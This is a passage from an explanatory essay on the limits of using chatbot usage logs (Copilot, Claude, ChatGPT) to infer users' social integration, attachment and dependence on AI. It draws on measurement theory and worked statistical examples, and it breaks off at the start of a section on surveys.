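# What patterns of AI use can and cannot reveal about people's relationships with AI

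## What social integration, attachment, reliance and dependence mean

Patterns of AI use are regularities in when, how often and for how long people talk to AI systems such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or the companion app Replika, and in what they talk about. The companies that run these systems keep records of the conversations. They and outside researchers use the records as evidence about the place of AI in social life and users' feelings toward it, though the records contain neither.

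In Microsoft's report *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) used software to sort 37.5 million Copilot conversations by hour, device and topic. They concluded that the patterns "paint a picture of rapid and deep social integration". Earlier in the report, they concede that classifying logs cannot fully reveal how people relate to AI, but they expect it to give insight into "the social integration of the technology". Social integration can mean two things, and whether the classification gives insight into it depends on which is meant.

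### Two meanings of social integration

In the Copilot report, social integration means the degree to which a technology has become part of daily routines, as the telephone and the refrigerator have. "Embedding" is a less ambiguous word for this. In sociology and public health, social integration means how many ties a person has to other people and groups, and how active those ties are. Cohen, Brissette and colleagues, in *Social Integration and Health*, define it as the extent to which someone participates in the social community.

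AI can become more embedded in a person's routine without their ties to other people growing, and those ties can grow while AI use declines. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the chatbot service Character.AI, found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. A student who moves to a new city, on the other hand, may talk to a chatbot every evening in October, make friends by December and then hardly open the app. An accountant who starts to use Copilot for every spreadsheet may go on seeing the same friends as before. A log of his use would show that Copilot is deeply embedded in his work but would contain nothing about his friends.

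### How researchers measure a person's ties

The second meaning goes back to the sociologist Émile Durkheim's 1897 book on suicide. *Exploring the feasibility of theory synthesis* quotes his conclusion that suicide "varies inversely with the degree of integration of the social groups" to which a person belongs. Catholics had a lower suicide rate than Protestants, which Durkheim attributed to the greater cohesion of the Catholic community. *The Social Roots of Suicide* describes the mechanism as dense relationships that bind members to a group and give their lives meaning and purpose.

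Durkheim treated integration as a property of groups. Health researchers later treated it as a property of individuals that they could measure with a questionnaire. Berkman, Glass and colleagues (2000) observed in *From social integration to health* that investigators used the terms "social networks", "social ties" and "social integration" interchangeably.

The Berkman–Syme Social Network Index covers four domains: marriage or partnership, contact with close friends and relatives, group membership, and religious attendance. *Social integration and risk of mortality among African-Americans* (Lee, Okuzono and colleagues, 2023) gave up to three points for each. A married person with six or more close friends and relatives, four group memberships and weekly church attendance scores the maximum of 12, while a person who scores 4 or less counts as highly isolated. The study followed 5,306 adults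 from the area of Jackson, Mississippi, for up to 18 years. After adjustment for age, sex, income, education and depressive symptoms, highly integrated people died at a rate 25% lower than moderately isolated people, and highly isolated people died at a rate 34% higher. The score therefore predicted mortality, though an observational study cannot prove that the ties kept people alive.

Cohen and colleagues used a finer index that covered twelve kinds of relationship, from spouse and parents to workmates and fellow volunteers. Respondents got one point for each kind if they spoke to someone of that kind, in person or by phone, at least once every two weeks. The researchers then gave 276 healthy volunteers nasal drops containing a cold virus. Volunteers with one to three kinds of relationship had 4.2 times the odds of developing a cold compared with those with six or more. The variety of relationships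 predicted colds better than the number of people in them did.

Neither index includes contact with machines, so talking to a chatbot for four hours a day doesn't change someone's score unless it changes how often they see people. Even online contact is a late addition. *Social Networks of Adolescents and Young Adults with Cancer* used a modified Berkman–Syme index to account for it.

The six-question Lubben Social Network Scale has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* gives the wording of the questions, which include "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?" and one about friends the respondent could call on for help. Each answer scores zero to five points, for a total of 0 to 30, and a total below 12 indicates isolation. According to *Social factors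 and the prevalence of social isolation*, a total below 12 means that the person has, on average, fewer than two people available for each kind of contact or support. Because the scale mixes contact with the respondent's view of its quality, *Trajectories of loneliness and objective social isolation* used only the two questions that count relatives and friends seen or heard from each month.

Loneliness is a feeling, whereas isolation is a lack of contact, so they need different measures. The World Health Organization, in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), describes loneliness as the painful feeling that arises from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have. The usual measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic* used its three-question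 form, which includes the question "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Respondents answer "hardly ever", "some of the time" or "often", and the total runs from 3 to 9. A person can be isolated or lonely without being both, like a contented hermit or a lonely newcomer with dozens of acquaintances in a crowded dormitory. A chatbot might therefore ease someone's loneliness without reducing their isolation.

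### Terms for bonds with AI

A relationship is a connection that continues across encounters, so that earlier encounters shape later ones. A marriage and a nodding acquaintance with a neighbour are both relationships, but they differ in tie strength, which is how close the people are. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) points out that the purpose a company built a machine for does not determine what relationship a user has with it. Banks surveyed 467 people who used AI for social purposes, and about three-quarters of them named a companion that ran on a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT.

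Banks defines machine companionship as a coordinated connection between a human and a machine that unfolds over time and that the person experiences as positive and values for its own sake. Affective use is broader and includes any conversation with an AI for emotional or psychological reasons, such as getting advice after a break-up. Companionship use is affective use in which the user treats the AI as a friend, a partner or company.

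Attachment is a term from the psychology of infants and their caregivers, which later researchers extended to adults. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists its four markers:

- proximity maintenance, the wish to stay close to the attachment figure;
- separation distress, which includes sadness and longing when the figure is absent or lost;
- safe haven, the use of the figure as a source of comfort in distress;
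- secure base, the felt security that lets a person explore, pursue goals and act independently.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) defines attachment strictly, so even a close, lasting and rewarding bond does not count if it lacks the safe-haven and secure-base functions. People do not always get all four attachment functions from the same figure. In *Attachment networks in young adults*, frequent contact was a poor guide to who gave participants security, because they sought proximity mainly to friends (a mean score of 11.3, against 2.6 for mothers) but relied most on their mothers as a secure base (9.7, against 6.2 for friends).

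In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), emotional reliance means how much people look to an AI for comfort and for help managing their feelings. This reliance may be harmless. It becomes emotional overreliance when it turns compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy, for instance when a user lets the AI decide whether their anger at a partner is justified. The paper distinguishes both from relational harm, its term for the adverse consequences that can arise from the relationship, so a person can show signs of overreliance without being harmed.

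Dependence means finding it hard to do without the AI. This need not be bad either. The questionnaire for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, gave people's dependence on glasses as an example. People can depend on AI for tasks (instrumental dependency), as when a programmer cannot work during an outage, or for emotional needs (relational dependency). Studies measure dependence with different questions, so a percentage of "dependent" users means little without the name of the measure.

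Problematic use involves loss of control, neglect of other things, or continuation despite harm. A teenager who loses sleep over a chatbot, falls behind at school and returns to it after each attempt to stop would fit the description. Frequent use alone does not. (Researchers disagree over whether bonds with AI are true attachments and whether heavy use is an addiction, and these working definitions leave both questions open.)

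### What a usage log holds and lacks

A usage log is a service's record of its conversations. Each conversation in Microsoft's sample was listed with its country, date, time and application, and the analysts used the application to determine whether the user was on a phone or a computer. Software then added a topic label, such as "Health and Fitness", and an intent label, such as getting advice. No researcher read the conversations. Other logs may also include a conversation's length, its text, or an identifier that links one user's conversations over months.

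*Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013) notes that logs can record what millions of people did, including things they would not remember or admit to. But analysts often cannot tell from a log who the people are, or even whether two events come from the same person. Logs also don't record what people intended, experienced or believed. For example, when someone leaves a page of search results without clicking on anything, the search may have failed, or the answer may have been visible on the page.

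Dumais and colleagues also describe an office communication system in which people were more likely to answer the phone when their status showed that they were busy. Nothing in the logs explained this, but a survey found that busy people thought calls were particularly important, because the caller had chosen to phone instead of sending an email.

### From an event to a relationship

A claim about relationships that rests on a usage log takes five steps:

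1. Event: a user sends messages from a phone at 1 a.m.
2. Label: software classes the conversation as a request for advice about health.
3. Pattern: across many conversations, health ranks high on phones at night.
4. Mental state: people who ask about health at night trust the AI, or want comfort from it.
5. Relationship: the AI is their confidant or companion.

Analysts can check the event against the server's records, the label against a human reading of the text, and the pattern by counting again. They can't check the mental state by counting, because the log doesn't record feelings. The relationship is even harder to infer, because someone can trust one answer without forming a lasting connection, and a pattern across a population may not describe anyone in it. For example, a million people who each ask one question at night produce the same total as ten thousand people who each ask a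 hundred. Only the second group could have made a habit of it, and analysts can't tell the two groups apart if the log has no user identifiers.

### Proxies and construct validity

Social scientists call something they want to measure but cannot observe a construct, and a measurable stand-in for it a proxy. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses socioeconomic status as an example, with income as the proxy. The simplest model sets status *s* equal to income *i*, and assumes that recorded income *î* contains no error, so that *s* = *î*. Both assumptions can be wrong, because income leaves out wealth, education and occupation, and records can misstate income. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up wages over a rolling month, so a claimant whose monthly wages of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and 29 April appeared to earn £2,000 a month.

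Attachment to an AI is a construct of this kind. Minutes of use might serve as a proxy for it, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses a closer one. Its core measure of attachment is separation distress, and its proxy for that distress is the sadness users felt each week when their conversations ended. This proxy concerns a feeling rather than time spent, though it covers only one of the four markers of attachment.

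A larger sample does not fix a poor proxy. Jacobs and Wallach describe each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter randomly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But people on dating websites overstate their height, so the average of a million profiles would be precise but too high. Similarly, a sample of 37.5 million conversations smooths out random noise, but if many of the people awake at 1 a.m. are at work, collecting more of their questions does not make those questions signs of loneliness.

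Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument captures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out the components that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish, which can be applied to minutes of use as a measure of attachment. Minutes have face validity because they look like a plausible measure. Their content validity is weak because they leave out comfort and security. Convergent validity would require minutes to agree with other measures of attachment, and discriminant validity would require that they not mostly reflect something else, such as using AI for work. Predictive validity would require heavy users to suffer more than others when the service closes.

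In Banks's data, the weekly hours of use that people reported shared only about 8% of their variance with their scores on a scale of companionship, a related concept. Loneliness shared less than 2%, and in a second sample of 249 people it had no link with the scores. Researchers who try to detect loneliness with sensors in the home face the same difficulty of inferring what people feel from what they do. According to *Sensor-Based Assessment of Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults*, they check their results against questionnaires such as the UCLA scale. A company could check its usage logs in the same way by giving a questionnaire to a sample of its users.

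### Two people with identical logs

Suppose two people each start a 40-minute chatbot conversation on their phones at 1 a.m., and both conversations are labelled "health" and "advice". One is a nurse on night shift. During a quiet hour she looks up the side effects of a drug and asks about her sore back, then rejoins her colleagues. The other lives alone and has spoken to nobody since the weekend. He asks about his palpitations partly because the chatbot is available at that hour. Their log entries match, so anyone who inferred from his entry that he was lonely would have to infer the same about her.

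Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, overestimated them in 2013. *ESM Versus Logs* attributes the error to heavy media coverage, which led people who were only curious to search for the same words as people who were falling ill.

Several further facts would help to tell the nurse and the isolated man apart:

| Further fact | Nurse | Isolated man | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
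| Working hours | Nights | Days, or no job | A question to the user |
| Content of the messages | Drugs, back pain | Symptoms, mixed with fear or talk of being alone | Text of the conversation |
| Use on other nights | Only during shifts | Most nights, more after bad days | Log linked by user |
| Contact with people | Many monthly contacts | Few or none | Lubben scale |
| Loneliness | Low | High | UCLA scale |
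| Purpose | To find something out | Comfort | A question straight after the conversation |
| Reaction to an outage | Looks elsewhere | Distress | Survey or diary during the outage |

No single row is decisive. Working nights can cut a nurse off from her friends, and she may be lonelier than the man. He may have a real worry about his heart and feel nothing for the chatbot. If he talked to it every night but felt nothing when it went offline, he would be an isolated, heavy user with no separation distress.

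## What the hour and the device of use reveal

The time and the device are the most dependable entries in a usage log, because a server records them without anyone interpreting the conversation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues built their Copilot report around these two entries and drew conclusions from them about companionship and trust.

### The Copilot study

The researchers drew about 144,000 conversations at random each day from 7 January to 25 September 2025, for a total of 37.5 million. They left out enterprise traffic and anyone signed in with a company or school account. Software gave each conversation one of 30 topic labels and one of 11 intent labels. Each set has one label for messages too vague to classify, like "Hi Copilot". The researchers then ranked the labels for each hour, day or month, with 1 for the most common, and published the ranks without counts or percentages.

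On desktop computers, "Work and Career" overtook "Technology" as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and education and science rose in the same hours. On phones, "Health and Fitness" was the top topic at every hour and in every month, while entertainment dropped during the working day and recovered in the evening. "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the ranking in the middle of the night and kept its higher rank until dawn. Phone use also varied less over the year, with 11 different pairs of topic and intent entering the monthly top ten, compared with 20 on desktop.

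Use also varied by day of the week and time of year. In August, programming ranked above games on weekdays but below them at weekends. Language learning and science dropped in the summer, as schoolwork did. Conversations about personal growth rose leading up to Valentine's Day, and those about relationships spiked on the day.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues were cautious about what logs can reveal, but they still described the phone as a "constant confidant for physical well-being". They wrote that users engage with Copilot as "a companion for personal improvement", and took the rise in requests for advice as a sign of growing trust. In Microsoft's announcement of the report, they left out the caution and called Copilot "a vital companion for life's big and small moments".

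The data support the early steps of this inference. The conversations took place at the recorded times, and with a sample this large the rankings are unlikely to be due to chance. The labels are less certain, since the report gives no accuracy figure for them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used similar software to study Bing Copilot, an earlier version of the service. It cites a test in which such labels agreed with human judgement at 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for subject, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good enough for broad patterns, but no observation supports the words "confidant" and "companion".

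The labels are a weak basis for those words. The most common pair on phones was health with *searching*, so the typical exchange was closer to looking up a drug's side effects than to confiding in someone. The "Health and Fitness" topic includes workout plans, while mental health falls under "Personal Growth and Wellness". The advice intent covers emotional support, feedback and brainstorming, so a widower who wants comfort and a couple who want names for a puppy can get the same label. The "Relationships" topic, which spiked around Valentine's Day, covers family, dating and love. A man who asks for help with a card to his wife adds to that spike, though his conversation is evidence of his relationship with her rather than with the AI.

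### Ranks, shares and counts

A rank gives the order of topics without their size. Suppose Copilot has 1,000 conversations at 2 p.m., 50 of them about religion, and 100 at 2 a.m., 8 of them about religion. With invented figures for five other topics, the rankings might look like this:

| Topic | Conversations at 2 p.m. | Rank | Conversations at 2 a.m. | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 300 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
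| Technology | 250 | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| Education | 180 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Health | 120 | 4 | 30 | 2 |
| Money | 100 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Religion | 50 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 | |

Religion rises from sixth place in the afternoon to fourth at night, and its share grows from 5% to 8%, but the number of conversations about it falls by 84%. A reader who saw only the ranks might wrongly conclude that people discuss religion with AI more often at night than in the afternoon.

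A topic can even rise in the rankings with no change in its share. If 5 of the 100 night-time conversations concerned religion, the same 5% as in the afternoon, religion would still come fourth as long as education and money fell to 4 each. With 30 labels, a topic can rank first with less than 4% of all conversations, so health's lead on phones may be wide or tiny. That lead also depends on how the analysts divided the categories. They separated programming from technology and games from entertainment, but kept health and fitness together.

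The researchers sampled roughly the same number of conversations every day, so their data also cannot show whether total use rose or fell. The announcement describes "a spike in activity" around Valentine's Day, but the published ranks show only that the topic of relationships rose relative to other topics.

Researchers who study Wikipedia have a better measure. Piccardi, Gerlach and West (2023), in *Curious Rhythms*, collected 3.45 billion page loads from English Wikipedia in March 2021 and converted each to the reader's local time. For every article *a* and hour *h* they calculated

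*D*(*a*, *h*) = Pr(*h* | *a*) / Pr(*h*),

where Pr(*h* | *a*) is the fraction of the article's readings that fall in that hour, and Pr(*h*) is the same fraction for Wikipedia as a whole. A value above 1 means that the article gets more attention in that hour than the general ebb and flow of traffic would predict. In the invented example, if those were the only two hours, 2 a.m. would have 8 of the 58 conversations about religion (13.8%) and 100 of all 1,100 conversations (9.1%), which gives a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio at 2 p.m. would be 0.95. With the ratio and the counts side by side, it is plain that religion is overrepresented at night and is still mostly a daytime subject.

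### Who is awake, and who has joined

Even if the Copilot ranks reflect a real rise in the *share* of religious conversations at night, that rise could come from a change in who is awake rather than from people growing more reflective. Costa-Gomes and colleagues write that the user's need shifts after sunset from "doing" to "being", but the people awake at 2 a.m. are not a random selection of those who were awake at 2 p.m. If students, insomniacs and night-shift workers devote 8% of their conversations to religion at any hour, and everyone else devotes less, the overall share will approach 8% as everyone else goes to bed, even if no individual's habits change.

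Research on Twitter had the same problem. *Situations in 140 Characters* found that tweets late at night described more adversity and negative experiences. Being awake at that hour might itself be unpleasant, or something bad, such as a break-up, might be keeping people awake. The pattern might also reflect the type of person who tweets at 3 a.m., when far fewer people are tweeting.

Daily rhythms also differ between countries, which further complicates the hourly profile. Piccardi and colleagues tested how well topic, device and country each explained the times of day at which Wikipedia articles were read, and country explained the most. Readers in the United States favoured the early morning more than average, while readers in Spain favoured it less. The Copilot sample records location only by country, and the report does not describe how the analysts allowed for time zones. They must have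 made some allowance, because the working day shows up clearly between 8 and 5. Even so, an hourly average over many countries may not describe the rhythm of any one of them.

The user base also changes over months. Between January and September 2025, programming became a less prominent topic on Copilot, while "Society, Culture, and History" became more prominent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say this shift probably has two causes: existing users broadened their habits, and mainstream users with less technical interests joined a group that had included many developers. They did not separate these causes because their analysis does not follow individual users.

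Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 individual Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024 and compared them with a daily sample of conversations from the whole user base. Across that sample, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users barely changed how they used Copilot, and where they did, the shift in the whole user base was about three times as large, mainly because newcomers arrived with different habits.

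The most active users also made slightly less small talk with the chatbot over time. We would expect more small talk if people were gradually coming to treat it as company, although small talk was rare from the start and the change was very small. Averages can also hide people who move in opposite directions, and Copilot in 2025 was a different product. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a nine-month trend in the rankings shows people deepening their relationship with AI.

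### Phones and computers

Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe Copilot as a colleague on computers and a confidant on phones. The contrast between devices is real, but people use phones for private matters of every kind. They have their phones with them in the doctor's waiting room and by the bed, whereas a computer in an open-plan office is a poor place to ask about a rash. People are also at their computers mainly when they are working. The sample excludes enterprise accounts, so it misses much of the work that people do with AI on office computers.

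Wikipedia use shows a similar split. Piccardi and colleagues found that mobile reading almost doubled in the evening compared with the day, while desktop reading did not. Desktop traffic dipped at noon and 6 p.m., around lunch and the end of work. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) adds that the same readers may come to Wikipedia for different purposes at different times of day. People can therefore use each device for different interests while having the same relationship with the service on both.

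In Microsoft's follow-up, *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 into 12 finer categories, and this time published percentages. General information accounted for over 40% of the conversations, and nearly one in five concerned a personal symptom or condition. Academic work and medical paperwork were among the most common categories on desktop but near the bottom on phones, where questions about symptoms ranked second.

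One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. A mother who uses her phone at 11 p.m. to ask about her son's fever is looking after him, but in the 2025 report her conversation would count towards the evidence that people treat AI as a confidant, because it is about health and takes place on a phone at night.

The follow-up also found that symptoms and emotional wellbeing made up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning. The researchers suggest several reasons: negative mood tends to build up over the day, people have more time to think in the evening, and fewer professionals are available. None of these requires users to have a bond with Copilot. The researchers also treat the match with the known daily rhythm of mood as suggestive evidence that their categories are valid,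 which works only because that rhythm exists without AI.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, OpenAI found that most health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Those hours cover 9 of the day's 24, so 62.5% of conversations would fall outside them if people asked evenly around the clock. The finding shows that people ask when they cannot easily see a doctor, but not that they prefer to ask at night.

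### The same rhythm in older logs

Costa-Gomes and colleagues claim that AI can "sync with human circadian rhythms in a way no previous technology has", but their report doesn't compare AI with any of the many earlier technologies, such as web search. Beitzel, Jensen and colleagues first showed that the popularity of search topics changes over the hours of the day, then examined billions of web searches in *Temporal analysis of a very large topically categorized Web query log* (2007).

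Health searches peak at night even more clearly than Copilot's health conversations do. *OK Computer?* used Google Trends to find when people in the United Kingdom searched for 50 common symptoms during one week in summer 2018. All 50 peaked between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and 32 peaked between 3 and 6 a.m. Google Trends measures searches relative to all other searches, so these peaks, like Copilot's ranks, do not show that more people looked up symptoms at 4 a.m. than at 4 p.m. *Increase in Search Interest for “Suicide” and “Depression”* found that searches for those words peaked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. in Poland, Germany, Italy and Great Britain.

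People also asked philosophical questions late at night before chatbots existed. In VICE's *What Your Late Night Google Searches Tell You About the Human Psyche*, the former Google data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz reported that between 2 and 4 a.m. people ask Google about consciousness, free will and life on other planets. He attributed this to boredom, anxiety and marijuana, and noted that searches for how to roll a joint peak about an hour earlier. An interview is weak evidence for his explanation, but the timing fits what researchers found on Twitter and Wikipedia.

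*Diurnal variations of psychometric indicators in Twitter content* (Dzogang, Lightman and Cristianini, 2018) analysed 800 million British tweets from 2010 to 2014, using 73 lists of words that psychologists associate with particular concerns and states of mind. One of the two main daily patterns peaked between 3 and 5 a.m. Words about death were prominent first and gave way to words about religion towards morning, while words for positive emotions were scarce. The study could not determine whether the same people's concerns had changed or different people were awake. Piccardi and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles on philosophy and religion drew more than their usual share of readers in the early morning.

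Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite a study of phone apps to support the idea that usage logs give insight into social integration. In *Falling Asleep with Angry Birds, Facebook and Kindle*, Böhmer, Hecht and colleagues (2011) recorded which app was open on the phones of 4,125 Android users over about five months. News apps were most popular in the morning and games at night, while communication apps dominated most of the day. People opened the fewest apps around 5 a.m. and the most around 6 p.m., but an average session lasted over six minutes at 5 a.m. and only about 40 seconds at 5 p.m. Night was therefore the quietest time by number of apps opened but the most absorbed by session length. Games at bedtime showed that phones had become part of people's evenings, which can be explained without supposing that players had a personal relationship with the games.

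How much a daily rhythm says about a relationship can be put in terms of odds:

odds of a bond, given the rhythm = odds of a bond beforehand × Pr(rhythm | bond) / Pr(rhythm | no bond)

People ask about illness and God at night in much the same rhythm when they use search engines and encyclopedias, which few of them regard as companions. The last fraction is therefore close to 1, and the odds stay roughly the same. The fraction would be large, and the rhythm would be strong evidence of a bond, if people with no bond to a service rarely asked it about these subjects at night. Someone deeply attached to a chatbot may also ask it about death at 3 a.m., but the hour can't distinguish that person from users who have no bond.

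A better test would compare Copilot with search for the same people, subjects and hours. If religion rose much more as a topic at night on Copilot than in the same users' searches, something about the chatbot would have to explain the difference. The explanation could be companionship, or that a chatbot is better than a page of links for discussing subjects like free will.

### Timing in the lives of individuals

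The Copilot study is fairly strong evidence of embedding. People use AI for work during the day and for private matters in the evening, at weekends and on holidays, much as they use search engines and phones. Timing also has practical uses. If symptoms and emotional problems take up a larger share of conversations when clinics are shut, a company has good reason to check how its AI answers them at those hours. But these patterns describe Copilot's users as a group.

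Timing would reveal more if analysts could compare each person's use over time. Someone who has written at 2 a.m. for years may work nights, while someone who has recently started may have lost a job, had a baby or fallen in love with a chatbot. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to link each user's history to facts about their life, such as whether they work nights or are isolated. *Investigating the Relationship between Timing of Tweets and Mental Health* took a similar approach with Twitter, linking 1.5 million tweets by 622 members of a British birth cohort to questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing and sleep that the members had completed on up to six occasions.

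However, a personal history is of little use without the content of the requests. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant over nine months. Use peaked sharply between 6 and 7 p.m., and most of the requests in that hour were to play music or control the device. From the timing alone, the peak might have looked like a nightly chat with a companion.

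When researchers do have outside information about people's lives, they may find that the timing of use changes in unexpected ways. *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity* compared psychiatric patients' searches in the six months before hospitalisation with those in the preceding six months. How often they searched did not change significantly, but the timing did. As hospitalisation approached, patients with mood disorders searched less in the morning, while those with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders searched less between midnight and 6 a.m. A system that flagged increased night-time use would have missed the change in the patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders.

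## What counts of conversation topics reveal

Companies that sort conversations by topic find that a few per cent are emotional or personal, while some surveys find that a third of people have turned to AI for emotional support or company. Both results can be right, because the companies report a share of conversations and the surveys report a share of people. The definitions also differ, and one survey's includes people who used a chatbot only to amuse themselves.

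### Shares of conversations and of messages

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic classed 2.9% of them as affective use, a category that includes advice on relationships, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. Most of these were requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

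The figure is lower still for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues sorted more than 1.1 million conversations in 2025 and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, according to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Practical guidance accounted for 28.8%, requests for information for 24.4% and writing for 23.9%.

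The two percentages are hard to compare because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of messages. Suppose someone has nine two-message conversations about recipes and one 32-message conversation about her divorce. The divorce accounts for 10% of her conversations but 64% of her messages. The categories also differ, so a question about how to sleep better after a divorce might count as affective in one scheme and as practical guidance in the other.

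In 2026 Anthropic published a study of personal guidance, which made up about 6% of conversations. That is twice the figure for emotional use a year earlier, but the two categories differ because people can want guidance on a decision without any emotional need. The figures therefore do not show that emotional use doubled.

The figures also depend on the product. Anthropic did not design Claude for companionship and trains it to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, which made up less than 0.1% of conversations. The company warns that services built for companionship may show very different patterns. A low share on Claude partly reflects what Claude will do and who chooses to use it.

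### How a classifier labels a conversation

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) gives the instructions behind the 2.9%. Anthropic took 4,459,238 conversations at random from 13 days in April 2025 and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the transcripts. The sorting had three steps:

1. The model answered yes or no to whether the main purpose was to generate content, such as a cover letter or a short story. Anthropic set those conversations aside.
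2. For the rest, the model chose every label that applied from a list of seven: counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, romantic role-play, sexual role-play, companionship and "other".
3. Anthropic dropped conversations that had only the label "other", and role-play in which the user had written fewer than four messages.

This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. That sample includes the conversations Anthropic set aside in the first step, so the share would be higher among conversations in which people were actually talking with Claude.

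The model was instructed to choose "companionship" when the user was seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or an emotional connection. These are motives, but the model had only the text of the conversation. If a lonely man chats about football for an hour without mentioning his loneliness, the model may well choose "other".

Three people sorted 100 conversations by hand to check the model's labels. They agreed with the model 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content generation, and 84.3% of the time on the type of affective conversation. These conversations came from users who had agreed to share them, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug, so they may not resemble the rest.

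High agreement can also hide large errors in a rare category. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of all conversations are truly affective, and that the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag about 2.6% of conversations, and 38% of those would be mistakes. A small rate of false alarms can therefore distort a share as low as 2.9%, and can distort one below 0.5% even more. Anthropic gives an example of a doubtful label. One group of conversations about handling difficulties in a romantic relationship was placed under "companionship" but probably belonged under interpersonal advice.

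Many conversations have more than one purpose. People testing an early version of the scheme struggled to agree on a single category for each conversation because users moved between subjects. Someone with trouble at work might ask how to deal with a colleague, then how to get promoted, then describe what sounds like burnout. Anthropic therefore allowed several labels per conversation. In every category except sexual role-play, most conversations also involved interpersonal advice. The Copilot study gave each conversation only one topic label, so a conversation about both a tax return and a bereavement would have been counted as one or the other.

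Even when a conversation has several labels, they don't show the order of events. Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that. A woman might ask for help with her CV, mention that she has lost her job, and still be talking to Claude at midnight. The classifier may label her conversation both "coaching" and "companionship", but a count of labels doesn't record that one led to the other. If she comes back the next evening to say how her day went, the software treats that as a separate conversation and doesn't link it to the first.

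Anthropic also left some emotional conversations out on purpose. In a separate check, it used the model to classify whether each of 116,015 conversations mattered emotionally to the user. Of those that did, 86% fell into at least one affective category. The other 14% often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic regards as requests for information. The isolated man who asks about his palpitations at 1 a.m. would probably be in this group, even if he mainly wanted someone to talk to.

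### From conversations to people

Anthropic did not analyse its data by user, so the 2.9% does not reveal how many people have affective conversations. It does set limits. Suppose that every user has *n* conversations in a given period, and that a share *p* of all conversations is affective. The share of users with at least one is then

- *p*, if the affective conversations all belong to as few users as possible;
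- *np* (or 100%, if *np* is larger than 1), if they are spread as widely as possible;
- 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if they fall at random.

If each user has 30 conversations a month and a share *p* = 0.029 of all conversations are affective, users average 0.87 affective conversations a month. These could all come from 2.9% of users who have no other kind of conversation. If nobody has more than one, 87% of users have one. If affective conversations are distributed at random, the chance that a user has none is 0.971³⁰, or 41%, so 59% of users have at least one.

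The range also depends on the period, as the next table shows for Anthropic's two figures. It treats "less than 0.5%" as exactly 0.5%.

| Share of conversations | Period | Users with at least one: fewest possible | At random | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (affective) | Month, 30 conversations | 2.9% | 59% | 87% |
| 2.9% (affective) | Year, 360 conversations | 2.9% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
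| 0.5% (companionship and role-play) | Month, 30 conversations | 0.5% | 14% | 15% |
| 0.5% (companionship and role-play) | Year, 360 conversations | 0.5% | 84% | 100% |

A company could report that only 0.5% of its chatbot's conversations involve companionship or role-play, even if most of its users have had at least one such conversation within the year. The same 0.5% could also come from a small group who use the chatbot for little else.

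The true figure is probably below the random one, because some people are much more inclined than others to talk to a chatbot about their feelings, and emotional use is concentrated among heavy users. It could fall below the minimum in the table, since some people have more conversations than others. If 1% of users had 87 affective conversations a month each, they would account for the whole 2.9%.

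Anthropic's appendix gives one clue about individual users, which is that the sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category. A handful of very active people therefore did not produce the result. But if Anthropic sampled only a small fraction of conversations, the figure would be this low even if every affective user were a heavy one. If it had sampled one conversation in 100, and each of these users had 30 affective conversations in the period, only 26% of them would appear in the sample, with an average of 1.15 conversations each. Anthropic also notes that its figure does not rule out heavy users.

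### What surveys count

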